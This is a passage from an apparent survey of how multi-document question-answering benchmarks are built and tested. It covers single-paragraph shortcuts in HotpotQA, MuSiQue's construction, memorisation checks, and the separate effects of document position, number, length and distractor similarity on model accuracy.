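M(Q, ∅) ≠ a

A proper subset leaves out at least one gold document, so a question with two gold documents has three subsets to check: the first document alone, the second alone, and neither. The second line is the closed-book test. A lucky guess can make either line fail for a single question, so testers usually compare average scores over many questions.

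Whether a question needs several documents depends on the distractors and the model as well as the question. One HotpotQA question is "Which former member of the Pittsburgh Pirates was nicknamed 'The Cobra'?" The first gold paragraph lists Dave Parker among current and former Pirates. The second introduces David Gene Parker, a former Major League Baseball player nicknamed "The Cobra". The second paragraph is enough to answer the question unless a distractor describes another player with that nickname. Then the model also needs the first paragraph to check which of the two played for Pittsburgh.

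*HotpotQA* presents "Which former member of the Pittsburgh Pirates was nicknamed 'The Cobra'?" as an example of multi-hop reasoning. From a sample of 100, the paper estimates that one paragraph is enough to answer only about 6% of the development and test questions. A careful reader needs both paragraphs to be sure that the Cobra was a Pirate, but a model that only has to name him can do so from one.

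### Answering from one paragraph

*Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning* (Min, Wallace and colleagues, 2019) tests how well a model can answer questions without combining paragraphs. The model uses BERT, a language model from 2018, and reads the question with one paragraph at a time. For each paragraph, it produces an answer and a score for how likely the paragraph is to contain no answer. The final answer comes from the paragraph with the lowest score.

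This model reached an answer F1 of 67.08 on HotpotQA's development questions in the distractor setting, while the best system on the public leaderboard in March 2019 scored 69.76 on the test set. F1 gives partial credit and the model can guess between two or three plausible names, so its score does not mean that two thirds of the questions need only one paragraph. On comparison questions that do need both paragraphs, such as whether Arthur Conan Doyle or Penelope Lively was born first, it scored 54.46, which is close to guessing.

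A test with people gives more direct evidence. Graduate students in language processing answered 200 bridge questions with one of the gold paragraphs removed, but not the one containing the answer. They reached an F1 of 82.06, compared with 87.37 for a different group who saw all ten paragraphs.

The researchers then went through 100 bridge questions by hand to see why one paragraph was so often enough.

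| Reason | Share of bridge questions |
|---|---|
| The question needs both paragraphs | 27% |
| Weak distractors: no other paragraph offers a competing answer | 35% |
| Redundant evidence: part of the question already identifies the answer | 26% |
| The question was never multi-hop | 8% |
| Wrong or ambiguous reference answer | 4% |

One HotpotQA question with weak distractors is about the former name of the animal protected by the Réserve Naturelle Lomako Yokokala, a nature reserve in the Congo. The dataset's keyword search returned mostly paragraphs about other nature reserves and islands in French-speaking places. These resemble the gold paragraph about the reserve, but not the second gold paragraph, which is about the bonobo, formerly called the pygmy chimpanzee. Because that is the only one of the ten paragraphs that describes an animal, the model can answer from it without finding out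 what lives in the reserve.

A model may need very little of the question to exploit this. When the researchers kept only five words of each question, starting with the question word, the single-paragraph model still had an F1 of 52.13.

The 27% is far below other estimates. *Multi-hop Reasoning Comprehension through Question Decomposition and Rescoring* (Min, Zhong and colleagues, 2019), which has the same first author, counts 184 of 200 development questions (92%) as requiring multi-hop reasoning. Part of the gap arises because the 27% excludes comparison questions. The rest is probably because the higher count is based on the reasoning that the question describes, while the 27% is based on the shortest route to the answer through the ten paragraphs supplied.

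#### Choosing harder distractors

Stronger distractors may help only partly, because a model can learn to handle them. Min, Wallace and colleagues took the 50 best keyword matches for each question and kept the eight that their model rated most likely to contain the answer. The model's F1 fell from 67.08 to 46.84, but retraining it with distractors chosen the same way raised its score to 60.10. When they restricted the distractors to the same type of entity as the gold paragraphs, such as people, the original model scored 40.73 and a model trained on the harder distractors scored 58.42. Most of the first drop therefore came from the model's unfamiliarity with the new distractors.

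Min, Wallace and colleagues conclude that a compositional question does not by itself force multi-hop reasoning, and that finding a small set of distractors that forces it remained an open problem. In their table, 35% of bridge questions have weak distractors, and better ones might fix these. Another 34% can be answered from one paragraph whatever distractors surround it, so better distractors would not help.

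### Testing for disconnected reasoning

The single-paragraph model shows that a shortcut exists, but ordinary models might not use it. In *Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?*, Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2020) designed a test for the shortcut that works on any model. They call the shortcut disconnected reasoning, which means that the model finds each fact separately and never uses one to choose another.

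In the paper's example, the question is which country became independent when the Cold War started. One gold fact is that the Cold War started in 1947, and the other is that India became independent in 1947. A model can connect the two by using the year from one to find the other, but it can also pick India without connecting them, because no other country in the documents becomes independent at a stated time.

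The test runs the model twice, each time without one of the two gold facts, and keeps the answer the model was more confident in. If that answer is correct, the model did not need to see the facts together. The test also combines the supporting facts the model listed in the two runs. There are 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1 ways to divide n gold facts into two groups, and if the model succeeds with any of these divisions, the test counts the question as answerable without seeing all the facts together.

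The researchers applied the test to XLNet, a 2019 language model with an answer F1 of 71.9 on HotpotQA. Disconnected reasoning could account for all but 17.5 of those points, and the remainder was roughly the same for a much simpler recurrent network. On a joint score for answers and gold paragraphs, XLNet was 14 points better than the simpler network, but only 3 of those points required connecting facts, so a shortcut could also achieve most of the apparent progress.

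The shortcut can explain at most 54.4 points of XLNet's score, leaving 17.5 that it cannot. XLNet may not have used the shortcut even for those 54.4 points, since a model that can answer from half the evidence may still combine both halves when it has them. The test also counts a model's reasoning as disconnected when the model has memorized the missing fact and connects it properly to the evidence provided, a weakness the paper acknowledges.

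#### Adding versions without enough evidence

The same paper proposes a fix that needs no new questions. Each question with two gold paragraphs gets three versions of its document set. Two versions each lack one gold paragraph. The third has both but lacks a randomly chosen distractor, so the model can't identify it by length. For each version, the model has to judge whether the evidence is sufficient and answer the question if it is. One wrong judgement reduces the score for all three versions to zero.

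If the paragraph on the Cold War is missing, a model that looks for each fact separately still finds India and may accept a paragraph about a war that began in 1950 in its place. It can detect the error only by comparing the years.

Trivedi and colleagues trained XLNet to exploit the shortcut as well as it could. It reached an answer F1 of 59.8 on the original questions and 40.7 on the repaired ones, so the repair still left much of the shortcut open. The second figure is a group score, which is stricter than ordinary F1, but the paper argues that grouping alone would not lower the score of a model that really combines facts.

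### Building questions from linked parts

HotpotQA's workers wrote whole questions, and researchers discovered the shortcuts afterwards. *MuSiQue* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2021) instead builds its questions from single-hop ones, joining two only where the second needs the answer to the first. One example, "What currency is used where Billy Giles died?", takes three steps: Giles died in Belfast, Belfast is in Northern Ireland, and the currency there is the pound sterling.

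The paper uses a small calculation to show why each link matters. If a model gets any single step right with probability p, it completes all k steps with probability pᵏ, which shrinks as the chain grows. Suppose it can also answer the last step without the earlier ones, with probability r, which does not shrink with k. If p is 0.8, a model that works through every step of a four-step question succeeds 41% of the time, so a model that answers only the last step and is right half the time scores higher. The builders therefore want r to be smaller than pᵏ.

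They built the dataset in eight steps.

1. They took single-hop questions from five datasets based on Wikipedia and removed probable errors, such as questions on which none of five trained models got even part of the answer.
2. They looked for pairs in which the answer to the first question is a named entity that the second question mentions. Automatic checks compared the two mentions to make sure they meant the same thing, and crowd workers later rejected only 8% of the pairs.
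3. They deleted the shared entity from the second question and let trained models attempt it, with its gold paragraph and nine distractors. If the models still found the answer, the pair was no use. The builders also dropped first questions that the models could answer without any paragraph. Only 26.5% of the second questions and 74.5% of the first ones survived.
4. They chained the surviving pairs into questions of two to four steps, some in a straight line and some with branches that meet.
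5. They divided the questions so that the training set shared no single-hop question, answer or gold paragraph with the development and test sets.
6. They gave each question 20 paragraphs. To find distractors, they searched with the single-hop questions after deleting the intermediate answers. They searched only among gold paragraphs from the pool of single-hop questions, so a gold paragraph does not stand out by its style.
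7. Crowd workers turned each chain into one natural question. The finished set has 24,814.
8. For a second version of the dataset, they gave every question an unanswerable twin. The wording is identical, but no paragraph in the twin's set contains the answer to one randomly chosen step. A model that misjudges whether either twin is answerable gets no credit for the pair.

A model limited to one paragraph scored 30 F1 points lower on this dataset than on earlier ones. The best multi-hop model tested reached an answer F1 of 49.8, compared with 78.0 for people. According to the paper, this gap is about three times as large as on earlier datasets.

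Some of the 30-point drop reflects harder questions, as the same group of people also scored 6.5 points lower than on HotpotQA. Better evidence that the construction worked comes from rerunning the filter in step 3 on the finished development set, where 79.0% of the second questions passed, up from 26.5%. But the models used in the second run had trained on the finished dataset, and they could still bypass about a fifth of the links. The filter was also limited by the language models available in 2021. The dataset is still used, for example in *ConRAG* (2026), and newer models may find shortcuts that the filter missed.

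### Keeping memory out

A model that has memorized the answer can answer without using the documents, however well the dataset's builders linked the question's steps. Llama 3.1's closed-book scores on HotpotQA show how much this can matter. The simplest defence is closed-book filtering, which means giving a model the question without the documents and discarding the question if the model answers correctly.

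This filter misses questions for which a model remembers only some of the facts it needs. Another MuSiQue question is who succeeded the first president of Namibia. A model may remember that the first president was Sam Nujoma but not know that Hifikepunye Pohamba succeeded him. It then fails the closed-book test, yet needs only the paragraph on the succession to answer. To detect this, a tester has to remove one gold document at a time and leave the others in place.

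The filter also becomes less effective over time, because later models know more. *LitTraceQA* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reduces this problem by using recent material, mostly machine-learning papers from 2025. A language model wrote each question from the text of the papers, and three other models then tried to answer it without the papers. In the resulting collection of 4,978 questions, all three failed on 61.9%, and exactly one succeeded on the other 38.1%. Since 60.8% of the questions are multiple choice, some of those successes were probably guesses.

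An audit of the same collection found that 3,228 questions (64.85%) have at least two gold papers. The other 35.15% have one, and Liu and colleagues recommend reporting these questions separately when the aim is to test reasoning over several papers. The audit counted the papers attached to each question but did not remove them one by one to check whether each is necessary.

Even when a question needs both papers, the model may not have to connect them. One LitTraceQA question requires the success-rate gains reported in two robotics papers and the number of real-world tasks used to measure each gain. One paper reports a gain of 28% across twelve tasks, and the other reports 42.5% across four. The full answer needs both papers, so the question meets the definition of needing several documents. Yet the model can look up each pair of numbers separately and put them in a table. A high score on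 questions like this would show that a model can find and collect facts, but not that it can use one fact to find another.

#### Changing the facts

Another way to stop models from answering from memory is to change the documents so that remembered answers are wrong. *MDBench* (Peper, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) starts from structured facts, has a language model edit them so that the question depends on several documents, and then turns them into text. The edits are mainly meant to create reasoning problems, but they also produce a new document set, which a model cannot have memorised.

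*PRGB Benchmark* (Tan, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) replaces the answer itself. The documents in its Placeholder-RAG-Benchmark have a gap where the key fact belongs, such as the date of a performance by Mozart. A program fills the gap with a value of the same type, asks the model the question, and repeats this with other values. The main experiments used three values per question and averaged the results. A model that relies on memory will give the same date each time, so it can match at most one of the three.

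The repetition also exposes unstable answers. Models from the Qwen2.5 family answered around 30% of the questions correctly with some values and incorrectly with others. A test with a single version of each question would have marked these right or wrong depending on which value it used.

The benchmark scores three abilities separately: filtering, combining and reasoning. Filtering means finding one fact among distractors, and combining means collecting several facts into a complete answer. Reasoning means comparing values or applying a general rule to a particular case when the documents do not state the answer directly. The table gives percentage accuracy on the English questions for some of the models tested, which date from 2024 and 2025.

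| Model | Filtering | Combining | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro preview | 94.89 | 85.32 | 76.09 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 93.18 | 82.13 | 76.51 |
| Qwen3 235B, with reasoning switched on | 90.56 | 78.32 | 69.97 |
| Qwen3 235B, with reasoning switched off | 83.95 | 66.37 | 67.15 |
| GPT-4o | 81.62 | 65.69 | 64.83 |

Every model in the table did worse at combining than at filtering, although the gold documents were in the prompt in both cases. Switching on Qwen3's step-by-step reasoning helped more with combining, by 12 points, than with filtering or reasoning.

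Incomplete answers are one cause. Asked for the shape of eucalyptus leaves, GPT-4o answered that they are lanceolate and omitted the oval shape given in the second document. Qwen2.5 72B scored 84.0% when a question named the two things it was about. It scored 56.4% when it had to list every value of one property, and 54.5% when it had to answer a general question by combining documents about particular cases. These models seem to combine facts much better when the question makes clear how many facts they need to find.

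A model that has memorized the real date may not follow a document that contradicts it, and Tan and colleagues would mark its answer wrong. Their placeholder scores therefore depend on both how well a model reads and whether it follows a document over its memory.

### Starting from the evidence

MuSiQue's questions require linking information from several documents, but the links were made by combining questions from unrelated datasets, and people seldom want to know things like what currency is used in the place where someone died. Several recent benchmarks instead use questions that need several documents because of how the documents already relate to each other or because of what people want to know.

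#### Trails within one long source

In *WILDTRACE*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) look for the evidence before they write the question. They divide a long document, such as an accident report or a novel, into overlapping sections. A program, with help from language models, records the people, events and dates in each section and links them wherever the text supports a connection. It then searches these links for useful patterns, such as several separate failures that together caused an accident. They then write questions about the patterns it finds.

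The builders then apply tests to each question that closely follow the definition. They discard the question if a model can answer it without the document, which removed 38% of the candidates. They also remove the pieces of evidence one at a time and discard the question if the rest still determines the answer. They check that strong models can answer from the evidence passages alone. Of 3,506 candidates, 481 (13.7%) survived. This suggests that questions that look multi-hop rarely meet the full condition, although some candidates failed for other reasons, such as unsupported facts.

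In WildTrace, the evidence for each question lies within a single document, and most of these documents are between about 100,000 and a million tokens long. WildTrace therefore tests whether a model can combine distant passages, but not whether it can keep separate sources apart. Its checks would work equally well on a set of documents.

Chen and colleagues gave 18 systems the whole document and the question. Three language models graded the answers against a list of required points. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest, at 75.3%, followed by Claude Opus 4.8 at 72.6% and GPT-5.5 at 71.0%. The average score across all systems depended strongly on how the pieces of evidence were related. It was 70% when several clues pointed to one person or event, 61% for comparisons, about 53–54% for chains, causes, explanations and the order of events, and 49% for questions about what would have happened otherwise.

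One question concerns two characters in a collection of stories, each of whom looks guilty because letters went missing. In one case, a relative burned the letters. In the other, a husband's letters did not reach his wife, and a marriage certificate later cleared her. Gemini 3.1 Pro explained the difference and scored 96.7. Qwen3.7-Plus found relevant facts and the common theme of missing communication, but it merged the two stories into one misunderstanding and scored 36.7.

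Chen and colleagues describe a typical failure in which models name plausible causes without explaining how they are connected, or get the right person but miss one of the conditions. But the strong models used in the checks could answer these questions when given only the evidence passages, so much of the shortfall probably comes from having to find those passages in a very long text.

#### Questions that spread over many pages

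The questions in *MoNaCo* (2025) depend on several documents because they are broad. Its 1,315 questions average 14.5 words, shorter than HotpotQA's 17.5, but answering one can take dozens of documents. The annotated steps for answering them comprise about 90,000 smaller questions, an average of 68 per original question. Of the smaller questions, 8,549 require a list, with a median of 5 items and an average of 16.2.

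When an answer depends on every item in a list, leaving out one page can change the answer, so the question needs several pages even without carefully chosen distractors. Testers can also use the annotated steps to see where a model went wrong. But because the questions are about the real world, a model may still answer some steps from memory.

#### Calculations over many documents

Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating Large-Scale Document Collections*, use questions that require a calculation, which makes memory much less useful. Their benchmark, MuDABench, has 332 questions about the filings of Chinese and US companies. Each question comes with about 15 documents averaging 150 pages. A simple question might require the variance of the companies' total costs in 2021. A complex one adds a condition, such as counting only companies audited by one of the four largest accounting firms.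 The model has to read a figure from every relevant filing, and one wrong figure usually makes the answer wrong.

The first system tested was GPT-4o with an ordinary search over all the documents. The second was a workflow that queries each document separately, puts the results into a common format and writes a program to calculate the answer. Two volunteers answered a subset of the questions for comparison. All figures are percentages.

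| System | Simple: facts found | Simple: correct answers | Complex: facts found | Complex: correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with search, 1 passage per document on average | 15.7 | 6.6 | 14.6 | 4.8 |
| GPT-4o with search, 2.5 passages per document on average | 21.6 | 10.8 | 26.2 | 4.8 |
| Workflow, mainly GPT-4.1 mini and DeepSeek models | 58.9 | 22.4 | 57.5 | 16.2 |
| Human volunteers | 89.4 | 83.3 | 81.2 | 73.3 |

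Only the two GPT-4o rows can be compared on the share of facts found, because the workflow was scored differently. On complex questions, more passages raised that share from 14.6% to 26.2%, but correct answers stayed at 4.8%. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that the main difficulty is combining the facts. This seems too strong, because nobody could reliably calculate a variance from a quarter of the figures.

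The paper's analysis of the workflow supports a different explanation. In 30 questions examined by hand, the plan was right in 90% of cases and the program in 93%, but every fact had been read correctly in only 30%. Small error rates add up over many documents, so a model that reads each of 15 filings correctly 95% of the time gets all 15 right only 46% of the time. When all the earlier steps were correct, the program gave the right result in about 86% of cases, so for these 2024 and 2025 models, reading every document accurately was harder than combining the facts.

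## Separating similarity, number, length and position

Suppose a model answers 80% of questions correctly from the gold document alone, and 70% when nineteen search results surround it. The added documents change four things at once. The context contains other text that resembles the question, the model has to choose among twenty documents, the input is far longer, and the gold document may sit in the middle. The ten-point drop does not show which change caused it, and the remedies differ. For example, better filtering would help against documents that resemble the question, but reordering the documents would help only if position matters.

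To isolate one factor, a tester has to change it and hold the other three fixed.

| Factor | What the tester changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Position | The place of the gold document | The documents themselves |
| Number | How many documents the text comes from | Total length, place of the gold text, similarity of the rest to the question |
| Length | The amount of neutral text | The look-alikes and the place of the gold document |
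| Similarity | Hard negatives or random distractors | Number, length and place of the gold document |

Length and position cannot be fully separated, because lengthening the input changes the gold document's distance from the start, its distance from the question at the end, or both. Testers usually keep the document's relative depth the same or average results over many positions.

### Position

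In *Lost in the Middle*, the best-known test of position, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) used 2,655 real Google queries, each answered by a Wikipedia paragraph. They placed this gold passage among 9, 19 or 29 distractors, which were the closest search results that lacked the answer. They then varied the gold passage's position while keeping the distractors ranked by relevance.

The models generally did best when the gold passage came first or last and worst when it was in the middle, so a plot of accuracy against position forms a U. GPT-3.5-Turbo answered 88.3% of the questions correctly when given only the gold passage and 56.1% with no documents (closed-book). With 20 or 30 documents and the gold passage in the worst position, its accuracy fell below the closed-book score. The prompt may explain part of this, because it included an instruction to answer from the search results, which gave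 a model that overlooked the gold passage a reason not to fall back on memory.

The U-shape remained after two changes to the distractors. Random distractors raised every model's accuracy, but accuracy still dipped in the middle. The dip also remained when the researchers shuffled the distractors and told the models that the order was random.

One possible cause of the position effect is that these models process text from left to right. If the question comes after the documents, the model processes the documents before it reaches the question. Liu and colleagues tested this with lists of random identifiers, in which the model had to find the value paired with a given key. With 300 pairs, the long-context version of GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 45.6% at the worst position. When the key appeared before the list as well as after it, the model scored 100%. Placing the question both before and after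 the documents barely changed the results on document question answering, however, so reading order cannot be the whole explanation.

#### Newer models

Later models show much smaller differences. *Make Position Uninformative* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured the curve for Vicuna-7B, a 2023 model, with 20 documents. Cuconasu and colleagues tested Qwen 2.5 7B in 2025 with one gold passage and four weak distractors. *MGAL* (2026), a multilingual benchmark of long documents, compares four models from 2025. The figures are percentages and are comparable only within a row, because the tests use different questions and scoring.

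| Model | Source | Gold text at the beginning | In the middle | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | Ma and colleagues | 62.8 | 52.2 | 63.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Cuconasu and colleagues | 80.8 | 79.2 | 82.7 |
| GPT-5 | *MGAL* | 80.4 | 78.9 | 80.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | *MGAL* | 75.4 | 77.4 | 71.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | *MGAL* | 77.4 | 75.9 | 77.7 |
| Grok 4 | *MGAL* | 77.2 | 78.8 | 80.3 |

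Vicuna loses more than 10 points when the document containing the answer is in the middle of the input. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash lose less than 2, Claude Sonnet 4 does best there, and Grok 4 improves as the document moves towards the end.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, repeated the 2023 design with 20 documents and five gold positions. On English questions, the gap between the best and worst positions was 6.8 points for the small Qwen3-1.7B and 2.1 points for GPT-5.2. With 500 questions, 2.1 points is about ten answers, and chance alone would separate the best and worst of five scores by a few answers. The accuracy of DeepSeek's models varied less with position when they reasoned before answering. Without reasoning, DeepSeek-V4 had a gap of 6.2 points in Arabic. Li and colleagues drew their distractors at random, so their results are weak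 evidence about the effect of position when distractors resemble the gold document.

The same caution applies to a much longer test in *Retrieval Quality at Context Limit* (McKinnon, 2025), which planted invented facts at even intervals in scripts of the television series *Friends*. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered all 26 questions about these facts correctly at every length tested, up to 92% of its limit of about a million tokens, but the scripts contained no competing facts.

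Position can still matter on harder material. *SynthDocBench* (2026) tests models with questions about charts in long visual reports, and four of its six models did worst on charts in the middle third. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the steepest decline, at 11.7 points. It is therefore not safe to assume either a U-shaped or a flat curve across positions for a current model.

#### When distractors move too

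A position that makes a model more likely to use a gold document also makes it more likely to use a distractor. Cuconasu and colleagues showed this by replacing a weak distractor with a hard one, a passage that almost always leads the model to give an answer when shown alone. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 7B in per cent, averaged over three datasets. The fifth position is closest to the question.

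| Hard distractor | Gold first | Gold second | Gold third | Gold fourth | Gold fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.8 | 79.0 | 79.2 | 79.9 | 82.7 |
| In third place | 75.1 | 73.8 | – | 72.4 | 76.7 |
| In fifth place | 72.9 | 71.5 | 71.6 | 73.2 | – |

Among weak distractors, moving the gold passage changed accuracy by at most 3.7 points. Adding one hard distractor lowered accuracy by 5.2 to 7.9 points, so for this model a single hard distractor mattered more than the position of the evidence. The hard distractor usually lowered accuracy more when it was in fifth place, where a gold passage helps most.

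Rearranging real search results achieves little because a good search tends to put both gold passages and hard distractors near the top, so any order that favours one also favours the other. Cuconasu and colleagues tried five ways of ordering the top five results with four models. No order was significantly better than a random shuffle for any of the models. For Qwen 2.5 7B, accuracy ranged from 68.5% to 71.7%.

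#### Learning a preference for position

Ma and colleagues show that training data can teach a model to prefer certain positions. Suppose the training examples list search results in order, with the hardest distractors first. A convincing passage near the top is then more likely to be a distractor than an equally convincing one near the bottom, so a model that learns from these examples will trust early passages less. If r_j is the probability that the passage x_j in position j is gold, then

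log r_j = log π(j) + log (F₁(x_j) ÷ F₀,ⱼ(x_j)) + constant

Here π(j) is how often the gold passage occupies position j. F₁ is the probability of seeing a given passage if it is gold, and F₀,ⱼ is the probability of seeing it if it is a distractor in position j. If the trainer places the gold passage at random and shuffles the distractors, π(j) and F₀,ⱼ are the same for every position, and an ideal model ignores the order.

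Ma and colleagues trained two versions of Vicuna-7B on the same questions, one with the distractors in search order and one with them shuffled. When the gold passage came first, the search-order model scored 53.3% and the shuffled model scored 62.2%. When it came last, the search-order model scored 67.5% and the shuffled model scored 65.3%. Differences in accuracy by position can therefore reflect the document order in the training examples as well as how the model processes long inputs.

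### Number

Adding documents normally makes the input longer. Levy, Mazor and colleagues (2025), in *More Documents, Same Length*, avoided this by lengthening the documents whenever they used fewer of them. They used MuSiQue, which has 20 paragraphs per question, and 2WikiMultiHopQA, a similar dataset with 10.

"More Documents, Same Length" keeps the two to four gold paragraphs for each MuSiQue question and removes distractors to leave 15, 10 or 8 paragraphs in total, or only the gold ones. It then extends the remaining paragraphs with neighbouring text from the same Wikipedia articles until the input is as long as before. The gold facts stay in roughly the same places.

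Most models, including Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 2 27B, did better with fewer documents, generally by 5% to 10% on MuSiQue and 10% to 20% on 2WikiMultiHopQA. Qwen2.5 was the exception, with similar scores regardless of the number of documents. Its predecessor, Qwen2, was also stable, so this stability is probably not specific to one model version.

The F1 scores of Llama 3.1 70B on MuSiQue, grouped by total length, show number and length together.

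| Tokens in the input | 2–4 documents | 10 documents | 20 documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 2,000 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| 2,000–2,500 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| 2,500–3,000 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| Over 3,000 | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.28 |

The questions and input length are the same within each row, and in every row the score is lower with 20 documents than with only the gold ones. Comparing scores down a column is less informative because the longer inputs belong to different questions, which may be harder.

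The design does not hold similarity fixed, though. MuSiQue's distractor paragraphs resemble parts of the question, but Levy and colleagues replaced the ones they removed with text next to a remaining paragraph, whether or not it resembled the question. A context with 20 documents may therefore contain more text that resembles the question than one with four, which could explain some of the loss.

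A second version of the experiment, with random distractors, makes this more likely. If having more documents were harmful in itself, scores should have fallen again on both datasets. They did on 2WikiMultiHopQA, but on MuSiQue the large models improved as the number of random documents rose. The study is good evidence that dividing a context of constant length among more retrieved documents can hurt scores, but weaker evidence that the number of documents is the cause.

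Levy and colleagues also tested the models on the questions without documents, and every model scored 0.08 or less. They take this as a sign that memory did not affect the results. But their prompt told the models not to use outside knowledge and let them mark a question as unanswerable, so these scores may understate how many questions the models could answer from memory.

### Length

To measure the effect of length alone, a tester has to add text that does not distract the model from the evidence. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) adds tokens between the evidence and the question and masks them, so they take up positions but the model cannot attend to them. With 30,000 masked tokens, the scores of Llama 3 and Mistral still fell by at least 7.9%, which the paper attributes to length alone.

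Liu (2026) disputes this interpretation in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*. Masking leaves a large gap in the positions, and models do not see such gaps in training, so the gap itself may cause errors. Liu compared masked text with the same text left visible. The model had to find a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in a long input and repeat the code.

With 32,000 tokens of visible neutral text, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 96% to 99%, depending on the kind of text. With that text masked, it scored 48% to 54%. When statements of the form "The secret code of the … is …" replaced the neutral text, it scored 11% to 21% at lengths from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens.

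The way a model distributes attention suggests why. Attention gives each token a share of a fixed total, and the evidence receives

a\* = e^(s\*) ÷ (e^(s\*) + Σ e^(s_j))

where s\* is the attention score of the evidence and each s_j is the score of another token. Suppose the evidence scores 10 higher than every neutral token. It would take about 22,000 neutral tokens (e¹⁰) to draw as much attention as the evidence, but a single rival with the same score as the evidence would draw just as much. In Liu's measurements on five models, the attention left on the evidence accounted for 35% to 58% of the variation in the loss, and length for 2% to 8%. These are correlations, since the experiment did not change the attention directly.

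Most of the drop in accuracy came from statements that gave a different code for the same word, which makes them conflicting documents rather than distractors. In inputs of up to 2,048 tokens, the five models scored 97% to 100% when no statement contradicted the evidence and 25% to 52% when at least one did. Statements about other words had little effect at these lengths. All of the longer inputs contained contradictions, so the drop to 11–21% does not show how similar but compatible statements would affect accuracy.

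Length may matter more when a task requires reasoning. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 59.1% with no added text and 57.5% with neutral text filling the input to 4,096 tokens. It scored 36.0% when blank space replaced the neutral text. The neutral text lowered the score only slightly here too, but Liu did not test visible text at greater lengths on this exam.

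Shortening an input can be as misleading as lengthening it, because cutting out the middle may also remove evidence and lower the score for that reason. *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (2026) removes only distractors. On BABILong, a test that hides facts in long texts, using this method to cut the input to a quarter of its length raised the score of Claude Haiku, a smaller model, from 0.196 to 0.279. Claude Opus and GPT-5.5 already scored near the top of the scale and had little room to improve. Haiku's gain combines the effects of length and distraction, because the cut reduced both.

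### Similarity

A tester can isolate similarity by changing the distractors' content while keeping their number and length fixed. *Separating Semantic Competition from Context Length in RAG Reading* (Repantis, Gawde and colleagues, 2026) used 20 snippets of 50 words each. In one condition, the gold snippet appeared with 19 hard negatives from a keyword search. In the other, lower-ranked snippets from the same collection replaced 15 of them.

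| Model | Exact match, gold snippet alone | With 19 hard negatives | With 15 of them replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 52.5 | 24.5 | 30.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 51.5 | 22.0 | 26.5 |

Phi-2 lost 28 points when it received the hard negatives and regained 6 when most of them became less similar. Four hard negatives were still there, so the remaining loss is not all due to length and number. The recovery also depended on snippet length. With 80-word snippets instead of 50-word ones, Qwen's exact-match score did not recover at all. Repantis and colleagues suggest that longer snippets make it clearer which passage answers the question.

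#### MUDDLE

Both of those models are small. MUDDLE, which Luo and colleagues released in August 2026, makes the comparison with whole documents and more capable models. People wrote its 270 questions and their reference answers about 85 long PDFs, such as research papers, product manuals and financial reports. Each question appears in five conditions: with its source document alone, with two or four hard negatives added, and with two or four random distractors added.

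The builders found four hard negatives for each source document. They searched research databases for papers similar to the academic sources, and the web for PDFs similar to the others. They kept a web result only if its TF-IDF similarity to the source was between about 0.30 and 0.85. A model then reviewed the subject and document type of the candidates that passed the leak check.

Besides the string check for the answer, an automatic gate rejected near-copies by requiring a Jaccard overlap with the source below 0.45:

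Jaccard overlap = distinct words in both documents ÷ distinct words in either document

Every hard negative also had to be 10 to 40 pages long. Finally, people reviewed 274 questions with their documents and flagged 42 for repair.

The random distractors for a question are hard negatives taken from other questions. They are therefore the same kinds of document as the question's own hard negatives, with similar lengths, and differ mainly in their relation to the question. Some random distractors may be on topic by chance, which would make the measured difference between the two groups too small.

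The models read all the documents as text and had to give a short answer, or reply "Not answerable" if the documents did not contain one. GPT-5.4-nano judged the answers, and the table shows the share it accepted.

| Model | Source alone | 2 hard negatives | 2 random | 4 hard negatives | 4 random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-mini | 0.763 | 0.737 | 0.767 | 0.707 | 0.748 |
| gemini-3.5-flash | 0.733 | 0.711 | 0.722 | 0.726 | 0.711 |
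| grok-4.3 | 0.744 | 0.733 | 0.726 | 0.682 | 0.707 |

Hard negatives lowered gpt-5-mini's accuracy more than random distractors did, with both two and four documents. Two random documents made almost no difference, although they more than doubled the typical input's length. Gemini-3.5-flash's accuracy hardly declined in any condition, and with four documents the order reversed, with slightly higher accuracy for hard negatives than for random distractors. Grok-4.3 did slightly better with hard negatives than with random distractors at two documents, and worse at four.

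#### Reading a difference of eleven questions

With four documents, the gap for gpt-5-mini is 0.041, or about 11 answers out of 270 (191 correct against 202). With two documents, the gap is 8 answers.

If two separate groups of 270 people had produced these scores, the gap would be unremarkable. The standard error of the difference would be about 0.038, nearly as large as the gap itself. But the same questions appear in both conditions, so Luo and colleagues use a paired comparison. They subtract the two results for each question and average the differences:

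average difference = (1 ÷ n) × Σ (hᵢ − rᵢ)

For question i, hᵢ is 1 if the model answers correctly with hard negatives and 0 if not, and rᵢ is the same for random distractors. The difference between hᵢ and rᵢ is zero when the model is right in both conditions or wrong in both, so the result depends only on questions whose outcome changes, and difficult questions no longer add noise.

The same gap of 11 answers can be strong or weak evidence, depending on how many answers change in each direction. If hard negatives make 11 right answers wrong and no wrong answers right, a sign test gives a probability of about 0.001 that a result this lopsided would occur by chance. If they make 30 right answers wrong and 19 wrong answers right, the probability is about 0.15. Pooling both sizes, Luo and colleagues report p = 0.016 for gpt-5-mini.

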